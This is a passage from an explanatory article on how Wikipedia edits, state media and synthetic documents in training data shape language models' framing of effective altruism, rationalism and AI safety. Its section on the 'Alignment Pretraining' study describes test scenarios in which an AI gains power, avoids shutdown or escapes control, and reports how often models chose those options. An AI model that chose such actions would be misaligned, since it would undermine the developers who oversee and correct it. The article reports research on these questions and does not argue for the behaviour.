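| Original Llama 3.2 1B | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on the control passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Training on the edits lowered the model's perplexity on animal-welfare text from 11.9 to 8.4, a fall of 29%. Loss fell by about 0.35 per token (ln 11.9 − ln 8.4), and the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose by a factor of about 1.4. The "32%" improvement in the paper's abstract is relative to the model trained on control passages, not the original model.

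In the last row of the table, training on random Wikipedia passages lowered the loss on those passages by almost as much, about 0.31. A model predicts the kind of text it trained on better than other text, whatever the subject. The abstract describes the animal-welfare text as "held-out", meaning the model hadn't trained on it, but the methods section describes testing each model on the two training sets. Some of the improvement may therefore come from memorizing particular sentences.

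Brazilek and colleagues note that all three methods measured how well a model predicts text, not what a chatbot would tell a user about a supermarket.

### Vocabulary and stance

Brazilek criticised this kind of evidence in a second study, *Assert, don't describe* (Brazilek and Dunn, 2026). A model that has seen the words "cage-free" and "cruelty" many times will predict them more easily, whether or not it has become more likely to side with the animals. Brazilek and Dunn first tried perplexity and MAGIC on pairs of passages that described the same scene in different language. When they matched the vocabulary of the pairs, the differences in perplexity almost disappeared. MAGIC's results shrank with more pairs, and the largest ones changed direction between versions of the dataset.

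They explain that two passages on the same scene produce nearly identical gradients, so the order of training can outweigh the difference between them. This limits what attribution can show about framing. The two sentences about FTX in the first section, which state the same facts but judge the movement differently, would be such a pair. MAGIC might show that a model had learned about FTX, but not which version it had learned.

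Brazilek and Dunn therefore designed a test of stance. They wrote 50 questions, each with one answer that favours animal welfare and one that acknowledges the concern but reaches another conclusion. The two answers share nearly all their animal-welfare vocabulary. The score is the average log-probability per token that a model gives to the first answer, minus the average for the second.

For training text, they made 1,000 pairs of passages of about 140 characters. The passages in a pair differ in one feature. In one pair, the first passage says there is a "moral duty" to free a trapped animal, and the second says there is a "protocol" for doing so. For each feature, they fine-tuned models on 100 passages that had it and, separately, on the 100 that lacked it. The table gives the difference in score between the two.

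| Feature present in the training text | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events set in the present | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
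| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

A tenth feature, first-person narration, made no clear difference. In the smaller model, moral vocabulary raised the per-token probability of the favourable answer by about 19% relative to the other answer (e^0.174 = 1.19).

This is better evidence that framing transfers than the perplexity results are, because the wording of the training text changed while its topic did not. It also suggests that an encyclopedia's style passes on less of a stance than an essay's. Wikipedia's editors rarely call something cruel or admirable in their own voice. They attribute such judgements to critics and often soften them. The experiment didn't include attributed insults, such as a New Yorker writer's charge that rationalists gave "safe harbor" to racism, which fall somewhere between assertion and description.

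The original models already gave the higher probability to the answer favouring animal welfare on 48 of the 50 questions. Most training runs lowered the smaller model's score. For example, passages expressing certainty lowered it from 0.774 to 0.688, and tentative passages lowered it to 0.496. For that model, much of the table shows how well different styles preserved an existing leaning rather than how well they created one.

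The five largest effects in the smaller model averaged 0.17, but the same features averaged only 0.04 in the larger model. Brazilek and Dunn suggest that the larger model may need more than 100 passages to shift, though severe harm and immediacy had about the same effect in both models.

### The claim about frontier models

Brazilek and colleagues claim that the 125 edits have already shaped how the most advanced models handle animal welfare. They didn't test any of those models. Their case rests on an estimate of dilution, the weakening of one document's influence as the corpus grows. They assume that influence is proportional to the weight *w* that developers give Wikipedia and the number of epochs *e*, and inversely proportional to the corpus size *N*. For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, with *w* = 3 and *e* = 3, compared with 1 trillion for their small model, they get

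> dilution = 15 trillion ÷ (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

They add that newspapers, trade publications and campaign groups report the same facts, which would reinforce the edits, and that larger models memorise more of their training examples. They also expect models to strongly associate edits in articles on well-known companies with those companies. They settle on a dilution of two to five times and consider their effects large enough to survive it.

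The arithmetic probably counts Wikipedia's extra weight twice. In The Pile, that weight consists of three passes over Wikipedia, but the calculation multiplies three by three and gets nine. With three passes, the dilution is 5. With Olmo 3's average of 0.7 passes, it is about 21. Olmo 3 is also a counterexample to the claim that every known mixture gives Wikipedia extra weight.

A bigger problem with the estimate of 1.7 is its starting point, because the measured effects came from fine-tuning on 236 documents, half of them edits, and not from pretraining on a trillion tokens. If the documents averaged 300 tokens, the whole set had about 71,000. By the researchers' own rule, spreading the same edits through 15 trillion tokens would dilute them by a factor of about 24 million, even with nine passes. That figure is no better as a forecast than 1.7, since a model doesn't learn in strict proportion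 to a document's share of the training text, but it shows that the estimate has little to do with the experiment.

The argument from other sources also weakens the claim in one respect, because a model that learned about a supermarket's broken promise from newspapers would know about it with or without the Wikipedia edit.

Brazilek and Dunn are more cautious than the earlier paper. They say the effect of such writing in trillion-token pretraining is an open question that no attribution method within an academic budget can currently answer directly.

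### Chinese state news

An experiment on Chinese news used far more text and examined models' answers. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model with little Chinese in its training data, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They used a different source for each version of the model: newspaper articles scripted by the government, unscripted articles from state-controlled media matched to the scripted ones by topic and date, or a random sample of Chinese web pages that excluded both kinds. They then gave each version standard post-training in English.

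The researchers asked the models 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and compared each answer with the original model's. After a model was trained on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original's. All three sets of training text made the answers more favourable, but the scripted articles had the largest effect.

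The models gave different answers when asked whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted state news answered no and described a mixed system. The version trained on scripted news also answered no, and described China as a democracy.

This is the strongest of these experiments on framing because the two kinds of news were matched by topic and date. Both covered similar events, so the extra effect of the scripted articles probably came from the government's wording and choice of facts, not from the subject. But the 80% figure measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much, so a slight change in tone counts as much as a complete reversal.

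Encyclopedia articles about the three movements would face very different conditions. Llama 2 had little Chinese training data to dilute the effect of the new documents, whereas a model has already trained on a great deal of English text about effective altruism. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a large volume of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other training data and is used mostly in one country. Wikipedia's six articles on the movements fall far short of the first condition, since even 6,400 documents is about a thousand times as many.

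Small languages may be different. State media makes up as much as 17.8% of Uyghur web data, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of government news in web crawls. Similarly, if a language has few accounts of effective altruism, one article could supply much of what a model learns about the movement in that language. The article might also affect the model's answers in other languages. In the Llama 2 experiment, training on scripted Chinese news changed answers in Japanese, whose writing shares many characters with Chinese, and to a lesser extent in Korean. It also changed answers in English.

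The researchers also measured how common such text already was. In CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl, 1.64% of Chinese documents shared long runs of words with scripted articles or with items from a government news app, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. An encyclopedia article likewise makes up a much larger share of the text on its subject than of the whole corpus.

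For closed models, the researchers looked for traces of memorisation. They gave commercial models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated text, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly. Researchers could run the same test with distinctive sentences from Wikipedia's article on LessWrong, including sentences that editors have since deleted. A correct completion would suggest that a model had trained on the article or a copy of it, but not that the article had changed the opinions the model expresses.

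Waight and colleagues conclude that state control of the media already influences commercial models, though their evidence for those models is correlational. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* extends the comparison to GPT-5.5 and 38 countries, but it too compares answers from existing models without changing any training data.

### Text about AI systems

The experiment closest to full pretraining, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), tested whether training a model on text about treacherous AI systems makes it more likely to act like one. It compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then midtrained on 50 billion tokens.

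One model trained on the ordinary corpus. Another trained on the same corpus with most discussion of AI removed, which affected about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two trained on the ordinary corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents, which other language models wrote in forms such as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and stories. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly.

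The test gives a model a scenario and two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action usually helps the AI gain power, avoid shutdown or escape control. In one scenario, the AI decides whether its successor will be loyal to the developers or to its own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from articles, blogs and podcasts on AI safety, and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

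| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to scenarios the documents didn't cover, while the bad examples had only a small effect that did not carry over. Removing ordinary discussion of AI also made a difference, so text that researchers didn't design for the purpose can affect the model too.

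The added text came to 5.5 billion tokens per model, more than all of the English Wikipedia text in GPT-3's training data. Each article question had about 2,800 synthetic documents on each side. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so their error bars cover changes in the wording of the questions but not any variation between repeated training runs.

In the pretrained models, text added later in training had a larger effect. Adding only 500 million synthetic tokens, in the last 1% of the original model's training, gave most of the benefit of adding ten times as many throughout. If this extends to encyclopedias, Wikipedia's use in midtraining could give it more influence than its small share of pretraining suggests.

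### Effects that survived post-training

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Text added | Comparison | Main result | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilek and colleagues | 1 billion | 118 Wikipedia edits | Original model | Perplexity of 8.4, against 11.9 | Not tested |
| Brazilek and Dunn | 1 billion and 7 billion | 100 short passages | Same scenes, different style | Score for stance moved by up to 0.19 and 0.11 | Not tested |
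| Waight and colleagues | 13 billion | Up to 64,000 articles | Original model and matched news | Almost 80% of answers more favourable | Present |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 5.5 billion tokens | Same corpus without the additions | 9% misaligned choices, against 45% | 9%, against 34% |

In the experiment on AI systems, post-training consisted of 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The final comparison in the table also used an instruction telling the model to be helpful, harmless and honest. The gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples narrowed from 36 percentage points to 25.

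Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. But when they added the bad examples late, the increase in misaligned choices persisted. Hostile text about a movement might therefore have a lasting effect, a temporary one or even the opposite of the expected one, depending on when it is added to training and what the developer does next.

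Neither experiment used post-training that targeted the behaviour it measured. The state-news models were post-trained in English but answered the main questions in Chinese. The safety examples in the other experiment dealt mostly with misuse and toxic language, not with AI systems seeking power. A company that trains its chatbot to be even-handed could remove more of an article's framing, though few developers are likely to write training examples specifically about the rationalist community.

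Post-training can weaken a stance without targeting it. Brazilek and Dunn cite a related experiment in which training on general helpfulness reduced the concern for animals that researchers had instilled during midtraining.

### Whether models learn more from reliable sources

The discussion so far assumes that a sentence in Wikipedia affects a model as much as the same sentence anywhere else. Wikipedia could have more influence than its share of the training tokens suggests if models learn more from sources that have proved reliable. Training could produce this tendency. Suppose that claims in an encyclopedia's style usually agree with the rest of the corpus, and claims in anonymous comments often don't. Learning the encyclopedia's claims would then help the model predict other documents more often, so training would strengthen the tendency to learn from text in that style.

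Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) explored this idea in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using language models and MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because nobody instructs the model to weigh its sources. It is uncertain whether models learn to trust Wikipedia in this way, since the tendency would have to arise from the uneven mixture of text in a real corpus.

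A direct test would be to train a model on invented facts about fictional movements, half written as Wikipedia articles and half as forum posts, with each fact repeated the same number of times. If the model later repeated more of the facts from the articles when asked questions that mentioned no source, that would suggest that Wikipedia's style itself makes a model more likely to repeat a claim. Running the test again with the facts swapped between formats would rule out the possibility that the facts in the articles were easier to learn.

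The experiment on AI systems suggests that a text's form may matter. Tice and colleagues found that long stories about virtuous AI companions improved a model's conduct much less than short, dense documents about specific scenarios. But the documents also resembled the test questions more closely, and the stories devoted many of their words to plot and scenery, so the result can't show that models give more weight to factual prose than to fiction.

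Text can also lose the authority of its source as it spreads. Only 12% of the web pages that matched Chinese state-coordinated text came from a known government or news site. A model trained on the other pages would often have no sign of who first wrote the text. Copies of Wikipedia articles on unrelated sites have the same problem, although they keep the encyclopedia's style.

### Text about the three movements

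None of these experiments trained a model on text about effective altruism, the rationalist community or AI safety as a movement and then measured how the model described them. The experiment on AI systems is the closest in subject, since its questions drew on the Anthropic and Redwood Research blogs, 80,000 Hours podcast transcripts and other writing on AI safety. But it tested what a model would do in the position of an AI system, and a model that always picked the aligned action could still describe AI safety as a rationalist preoccupation.

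The missing experiment looks feasible. Researchers could write two versions of Wikipedia's AI safety article of the same length and tone, one with the current history and one that adds LessWrong and effective altruism. They could train copies of a model on each version and compare how the copies describe AI safety before and after post-training. Using pairs of answers with matched vocabulary would help to distinguish a change of stance from familiarity with the names.

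Varying the number of repetitions would matter most. An effect that appears only after thousands of copies would be weak evidence about the influence of a single encyclopedia article. Tice and colleagues report that a full training run takes about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, but they made their late additions by training a finished model on only a billion more tokens. A university group could probably do that for several versions of the article, with enough repeated runs to tell a real difference from chance.

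## What models say about these movements without searching the web

Until someone runs such an experiment, the closest substitute is to look at what finished models write about the movements without searching the web. The LLMpedia project has collected a large amount of this text as encyclopedia articles, which readers can compare with Wikipedia's. Members of the EA Forum have run smaller tests, asking chatbots moral questions and scoring how closely the answers follow effective altruism.

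### An encyclopedia written from memory

For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models write roughly 1.3 million articles using only the knowledge stored in their parameters. They wanted to see what a model brings up unprompted, since test questions cover only what their writers thought to ask.

Each model started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. It planned six or seven section headings, wrote the article with links to other subjects, then wrote articles on those subjects, and so on. A subject's hop number is the number of links between it and Bush. Before adding a linked subject to the queue, the program merged variant spellings, had the model reject general terms such as "engineer", and looked for duplicates such as Germany and Deutschland.

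GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, wrote 1,008,947 articles this way. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 120,000 each. When the first 120,000 subjects from each model are combined, only 20,417 of the distinct subjects, or 7.3%, appear in all three collections. The DeepSeek model is listed as V3-0324 in the paper but as V3.2, a later release, on the website, so its training data is hard to date.

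To check the articles, another model extracted up to ten claims from each one in a sample and compared them with evidence that the program had found using only the subject's name. It marked each claim as supported, refuted or, where the evidence didn't settle the matter, insufficient. Two measures follow from these verdicts:

> true rate = supported claims ÷ all claims
>
> precision = supported claims ÷ (supported + refuted claims)

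Wikipedia had articles on 567 of 1,000 random subjects from GPT-5 mini's collection. It supported 68.4% of the claims about those subjects, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled, with a precision of 97.1%. For subjects missing from Wikipedia, the researchers used other reference, government and news sites, which supported 57.6% of the claims where they had anything usable. The 57.6% figure was 63.2% in an earlier abstract, which OpenTrain's *LLMpedia* reproduces.

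The unsettled claims are hard to interpret. From hop 1 to hop 6 the true rate fell from 94% to 56%, while the share of refuted claims stayed at 2% or below. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model isn't asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects, only more facts that the evidence doesn't cover. Their companion paper about the website, *LLMPEDIA* (2026), more cautiously allows that some of these claims may be plausible inventions. In one of its examples, an article about an annual computational linguistics conference, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and contradicted none, and other websites supported five of the remaining six. For an obscure subject, there may be no other websites to check.

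Saeed and Razniewski also stress that 68.4% is more than 21 points below the model's score on the MMLU exam questions. The two numbers measure different things, because an exam answer is right or wrong, whereas a true claim lowers the true rate if Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

Their test on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited subjects is more useful for tracing framing. They compared word frequencies, giving rare words more weight, on a scale where 1 means the same vocabulary in the same proportions. GPT-5 mini's articles scored 0.26 against Wikipedia's, while Grokipedia's scored 0.49. Wikipedia supported 86.0% of the claims in GPT-5 mini's articles and 79.1% of those in Grokipedia's, though Grokipedia's articles were more than three times as long and had more room for details that Wikipedia lacks. A model writing from memory is evidently not reciting Wikipedia, but it could still have kept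 Wikipedia's choice of facts. Framing markers are a way to check whether it has.

### LessWrong, marker by marker

DeepSeek's version of the LLMpedia article *LessWrong* begins by describing the site as a forum devoted to "the cultivation of rationality" and to existential risk, and calls it a hub for the effective altruism and AI alignment communities. GPT-5 mini's version lists the site's subjects as rationality, decision theory and AI alignment, and associates it with transhumanism, effective altruism and machine learning.

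| Framing marker | Wikipedia, autumn 2026 | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims in the subject's own terms | Body | Lead | Topics only |
| Endorsement by named scientists | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Roko's basilisk | Lead and body | Absent | Absent |
| Neoreaction | Lead and body | Absent | Absent |
| The Zizians | Lead and body | Absent | Absent |
| Collapse of FTX | Body | Absent | Absent |
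| Comparison to a cult | Body | Absent | Absent |
| Allegations of sexual misconduct | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The term TESCREAL | Link only | Absent | Absent |

All three controversies in Wikipedia's lead are missing from both models' articles. The Zizians' absence proves little, because they became widely known only in 2025 and the models may have trained on older text. The basilisk's absence is stronger evidence against Wikipedia's influence, because the basilisk dates from 2010 and earlier versions of Wikipedia's article treated it more harshly than the current one does. If Wikipedia's selection of facts governed what models write about LessWrong, the basilisk should have been among the first things to appear.

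Both models' accounts of the site include the criticism that it is insular. In DeepSeek's article, critics "including some from within the effective altruism movement" find the culture insular, too deferential to founders such as Yudkowsky, and prone to speculation about when advanced AI will arrive. They also say its jargon keeps newcomers out. According to the article, these arguments often take place on two rationalist blogs, Slate Star Codex and its successor. This reads like a community's criticism of itself, and the article does not mention The New Yorker's complaint about scientific racism.

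GPT-5 mini's article attributes worries about insularity, recruitment and "epistemic norms" to The Atlantic, The New York Times, The Guardian and unnamed academics at Oxford and Princeton. It names no journalist or story from those outlets, so it isn't much evidence that the model learned its account from the press.

DeepSeek's account also gives LessWrong a larger role in AI safety than Wikipedia's AI safety article does, which leaves the site out of the field's history. The account describes the forum as "the birthplace of the organized AI alignment research field" and as an inspiration for the founding of Anthropic. The same model's article on AI safety would show whether it also leaves LessWrong out of the field's history, as Wikipedia's does.

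### Yudkowsky and his institute

One article per model is weak evidence, but LLMpedia has several on closely related subjects. Each model wrote one article about Yudkowsky and two about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI alignment nonprofit he founded, because the program failed to match the full name with the initials. None of these six articles or the two on LessWrong mentions Roko's basilisk, neoreaction, FTX or a comparison to a cult.

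The duplicate articles roughly show how much a model varies from one article to the next. In LLMpedia, DeepSeek's version of *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the organisation's name change to 2012, while its version of *MIRI* dates it to 2013. The first mentions only anonymous critics who doubt the institute's assumptions about advanced AI, while the second names the roboticist Rodney Brooks. GPT-5 mini lists three founders in its version of *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* but only Yudkowsky in its version of *MIRI*, where Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun appear as critics.

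Whether an article mentions a particular critic seems to be partly chance, so a marker found in only one article is weak evidence. The basilisk's absence from all eight articles is harder to explain by chance, although the articles aren't independent, because two models wrote them all under nearly the same instructions.

Both models also wrongly describe the institute, which they date to 2000, as emerging from discussions on LessWrong, a site that Yudkowsky launched in 2009. They associate the two without having learned which came first, so a model's weights can retain an association without the facts that explain it.

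LLMpedia's articles on Eliezer Yudkowsky differ in how much criticism they include. DeepSeek's version calls him "often controversial" but has no section on criticism, while GPT-5 mini's has a long one covering his tone, his forecasts and disputes over how the community moderates itself. Wikipedia and magazine articles include more colourful material.

### Effective altruism

Wikipedia's lead on effective altruism covers the bankruptcy of FTX and women's accounts of sexual misconduct. GPT-5 mini's version of the LLMpedia article *Effective Altruism* includes neither. It lists Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, among donors and entrepreneurs, between Dustin Moskovitz and Peter Thiel. The infobox in LLMpedia's *Centre for Effective Altruism* lists him as one of three key people. GPT-5 mini came out in 2025, nearly three years after the bankruptcy, so its training data almost certainly included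 reports of it.

The article's criticism concerns measurement, demanding moral standards, fairness and the influence of rich donors. Only the last is even loosely related to the scandals.

GPT-5 mini wrote a second article on the movement by accident. LLMpedia's *EA* came from a link in an article on Vivendi Universal Games, a video game publisher, where "EA" presumably stood for Electronic Arts. Given just the two letters, the model wrote about effective altruism. Similarly, LLMpedia's *EA Motive* came from an article on a games studio but describes the motives of effective altruists. The link to "MIRI" came from an article called "SOFIA", the name of an airborne infrared observatory, and may have meant the infrared instrument on the James Webb Space Telescope. These cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that the movements feature prominently in the model's training data.

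Like the first article, the accidental one omits FTX. It says the movement's critics think the emphasis on numbers can push aside "systemic causes, local knowledge, and rights-based approaches". Wikipedia's lead also reports the complaint about systemic change, but critics have made it in many other places, so the overlap doesn't show where the model learned it.

### How the instructions affect the articles

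Each article is a single attempt, and Saeed and Razniewski warn that an omission doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. GPT-5 mini might explain the basilisk fluently if asked. The articles do show which facts a model includes in a general introduction, which is part of how it frames the subject.

But the instructions also influence the selection. Saeed and Razniewski told the models to include 50 to 100 links in an article on a famous subject and at least three to five in every sentence, using only proper names. This explains much of the odd prose. GPT-5 mini's article on LessWrong even mentions the physicist Frank Wilczek, MIT Press and the Hoover Institution. Its article on effective altruism lists John Rawls, one of the best-known critics of utilitarianism, among philosophers associated with utilitarian arguments. Counts of associations in these articles would mostly reflect the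 link quota.

The models may have left out the scandals because the standard instruction to write in a "neutral, evidence-based register" steers them away from anything that resembles gossip. The quota does not explain the omissions, because FTX, Curtis Yarvin and the Zizians are all proper names that a model short of links could have used.

In a separate experiment in the same paper, the researchers had each model write about the same subjects with neutral, left-leaning and conservative instructions, then counted words from fixed lists. On Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning articles used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 words than the conservative ones. Of 648 statistical comparisons across three topics, 37 showed a clear difference after correction for the number of tests. Precision differed by at most 3.6 points between versions. A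 few sentences of instructions can therefore change how a model frames a contested subject while its accuracy stays about the same. This implies that a model has no single framing of LessWrong, because its framing varies with the request.

### Two moral questions

On 9 May 2026, a member of the EA Forum put two questions to ten configurations of seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Neither question asked for a description. One was "If you had some money to give away, where would you give it?" The other asked for the best jobs "morally speaking" and told the model to pick an answer even though people disagree.

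The member scored each answer by how openly it relied on effective altruism.

| Score | Meaning | Answers on money | Answers on careers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Endorses effective altruism by name as the right framework | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Endorses its principles without the name | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | Favourably cites an associated framework or organisation | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | None of these | 3 | 0 |

Five of the ten answers about money followed the movement's principles. Three showed no explicit influence, though they still ranked effective global health charities first or second. Seven of the answers about careers followed the principles, and seven ranked work on catastrophic AI risk first or second. Seven also recommended earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate more, but none ranked it higher than fourth.

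Forum members then tried to reproduce the results. Claude can still receive a user's standing instructions in private chats, so one member sent the money question to the models through OpenRouter, which bypasses those settings, and got the same pattern. Another got similar answers from the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Asking in French or Spanish made little difference, although answers varied a good deal between attempts. When asked about voluntary giving in Islam or the Jewish duty of charity, Claude still included a paragraph on high-impact global giving. It left the movement out of its advice on zakat, the obligatory Muslim alms, where religious rules limit who can receive the money.

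Other attempts failed. The member who ran the test asked a relative, who gives generously to local and Catholic charities, to put the money question to the free versions of three chatbots in her own words. Claude scored 2, ChatGPT 1 and Gemini 0. Another forum member wrote to Gemini as a parent who wanted to do more for others after their child's trip to hospital, and its replies contained nothing resembling effective altruism. Someone else asked several chatbots to divide a million dollars, and none allocated any of it to animals, one of the movement's main causes.

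The member who ran the test later added a note that the results were more sensitive to the prompt than expected. On the career question, for example, the model typically gave a noncommittal reply with no concrete advice when the prompt lacked the sentence telling it to pick an answer.

A shorter exercise, published on the forum earlier in the year, had similar results. Its organisers spent an hour asking ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok six ordinary questions about charity, and scored the answers from 1 to 5 for agreement with evidence-based recommendations. Answers to "What are the best charities in the world" averaged 4.3, largely because the models kept recommending GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, and its favourite malaria charity. Answers about the best non-profits in Africa averaged 2.2. Answers to "how can i help animals" averaged 1.3 and barely mentioned farm animals.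 When the organisers asked why, all three models gave figures on the scale of factory farming and cited sources close to the movement, so they had the information but had left it out of their first answers.

The charity exercise is a poor test of what models know without searching the web, because some of the chatbots were citing web pages. ChatGPT based most of one answer on a single obscure site. The May test is better on this point but still uncertain, since a private chat hides a user's history without necessarily switching off web search. The chatbots also ranked differently in the two tests, with Grok first in the charity exercise but scoring only 1 on both questions in May.

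### Describing a movement and using its ideas

The May results show that models use effective altruism's ideas, which doesn't mean they would assess the movement favorably. A person can choose charities with GiveWell's figures and still consider the movement arrogant, and a model can recommend malaria nets in one conversation and list the movement's faults in the next.

In an experiment on social media, one user asked Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini whether they considered themselves effective altruists. Claude called some of the core commitments appealing but declined the label. It mentioned criticism that the movement puts too much weight on what it can measure, puts concern for the distant future ahead of urgent needs, and concentrates influence among a few people. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that they have no personal beliefs.

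The difference matters for tracing sources because the two abilities probably come from different text. An encyclopedia article is well suited to teaching a model how to describe effective altruism. Advice about where the next dollar does the most good appears in charity evaluations, career guides and forum posts, and Wikipedia's article can contain only a small part of it. The forum tests are therefore weak evidence about Wikipedia's influence, even if their results are sound.

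### Rival causes

Wikipedia, the movements' own writing, the press and post-training would each be expected to leave different traces.

If Wikipedia were the main source, models' introductions should resemble its leads, and their opening definitions sometimes do. GPT-5 mini introduces effective altruism as "using evidence and reason" to improve lives, much like the proponents' definition near the top of Wikipedia's article. But journalists and the movement's websites use that definition too. The models' articles don't follow the more distinctive parts of Wikipedia's leads, which cover the basilisk, neoreaction and FTX.

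The same omissions are also evidence, perhaps stronger evidence, that the models did not learn their framing from the press. Magazines and newspapers have written about these movements mostly when something went wrong, and a model that had learned its framing of rationalists from journalists would be unlikely to leave all of that out.

The movements' own writing would explain more of the evidence than encyclopedia text would, including DeepSeek's fluency in rationalist jargon, criticism that sounds as if it came from insiders, and how readily models apply the movement's principles to a question about money. There is also far more of it. One forum member offered a simple version of this explanation for the May results, arguing that hardly anyone asks where to give money without having a cause in mind, and that much of the good writing on the question comes from people close to effective altruism.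 A model might just be giving the most common answer to an unusual question. The member who ran the test replied that the prompt never asked how to do the most good, and that a model could as easily have favoured a cause close to its developer.

Post-training could explain the rest. Companies train assistants to be even-tempered and careful about accusations against living people, which would produce articles like those the models wrote, with a section on criticism and no mention of scandals. Post-training might also favour impartial, evidence-based advice on charity, regardless of the pretraining data. The member who ran the May test doubted that sympathetic developers had put the movement's ideas there on purpose, because Claude's answers showed the tendency no more strongly than ChatGPT's or Gemini's. The scores support this for Gemini, which averaged 1.8 over the two questions, the same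 as Claude, while ChatGPT averaged 1.5. But six answers per company are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and companies that train their assistants in similar ways could all have produced the tendency unintentionally.

Researchers can compare a pretrained model with the assistant made from it by using open models whose developers publish both versions. If the pretrained model often brought up Roko's basilisk when continuing an article about LessWrong, and the assistant never mentioned it, post-training would be the likely reason. The comparison would not separate the influence of Wikipedia, the press and the forums.

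### A before-and-after test

Because Wikipedia records the date of every edit, researchers could use those dates to help separate its influence from that of the other sources. They could find an edit that changed how an article frames its subject, then compare models whose training data end before the edit with models whose data end after it.

The test needs an edit that editors made for their own reasons while writing elsewhere stayed the same. The addition of FTX to the effective altruism article would be useless, because newspapers and forums changed their coverage at the same time. One candidate is in the article on existential risk, where editors moved the argument about humans' dominance of other species out of the lead sometime after early 2024. Researchers could ask models to explain existential risk from AI and count how many answers begin with that argument.

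Newer models also differ from older ones in size, post-training and much else, so a simple comparison would mislead. The remedy is to track a second feature that the edit didn't affect, such as another argument that stayed where it was in an article. If *A* is the share of answers with the feature that changed and *C* the share with the one that didn't, then

> estimated effect = (*A* after − *A* before) − (*C* after − *C* before)

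Suppose the argument about other species opens 30% of older models' answers and 12% of newer models' answers, while the comparison argument falls from 25% to 20%. The first drops by 18 percentage points and the second by 5, so the estimated effect is a drop of 13 points. Subtracting the comparison argument's drop removes any general drift towards shorter or more cautious answers, provided that drift would have affected both arguments equally.

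Asking each model the question 200 times, in several wordings and with search switched off, would estimate its share to within about six or seven points either way. That precision is easy to get but can give false confidence. With only two models, a quirk of one company's post-training could account for the whole difference, however many answers are collected. Testing several model families on each side of the date would help much more than collecting extra answers, and so would repeating the test with dozens of edits made at different times. The volunteers' edits on animal welfare would suit this, since each has a date and a checkable fact, although newspapers reported some of the same facts.

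The main practical difficulty is knowing how old a model's copy of Wikipedia is. A company's stated cutoff applies to its newest data, and the Wikipedia copy may be much older, as Olmo 3's was by more than a year and a half. Passages that editors added make better tests than passages they deleted, because no model could have learned an added passage from Wikipedia before it was written, while mirror sites can keep passing deleted text to new models for years.

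## How often chatbots cite Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Wikipedia is one of the sites that ChatGPT cites most, according to marketing firms that have counted the links in millions of chatbot answers. Grokipedia had a much smaller share of citations in January 2026, and its share has fallen since. Chatbots usually show links to their sources when they search the web, but when they answer without searching, nobody can see which text their framing came from.

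### How a chatbot searches

According to OpenAI, ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question as one or more targeted queries, sends them to outside search providers, and may send narrower queries after reviewing the first results. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks about cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8, and ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then for "CHS-114 conference 2025".

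Google has two products of this kind. AI Overviews are summaries that appear with ordinary search results, and AI Mode is a conversational form of search. Google says both may run several related searches on different subtopics, a technique it calls "query fan-out".

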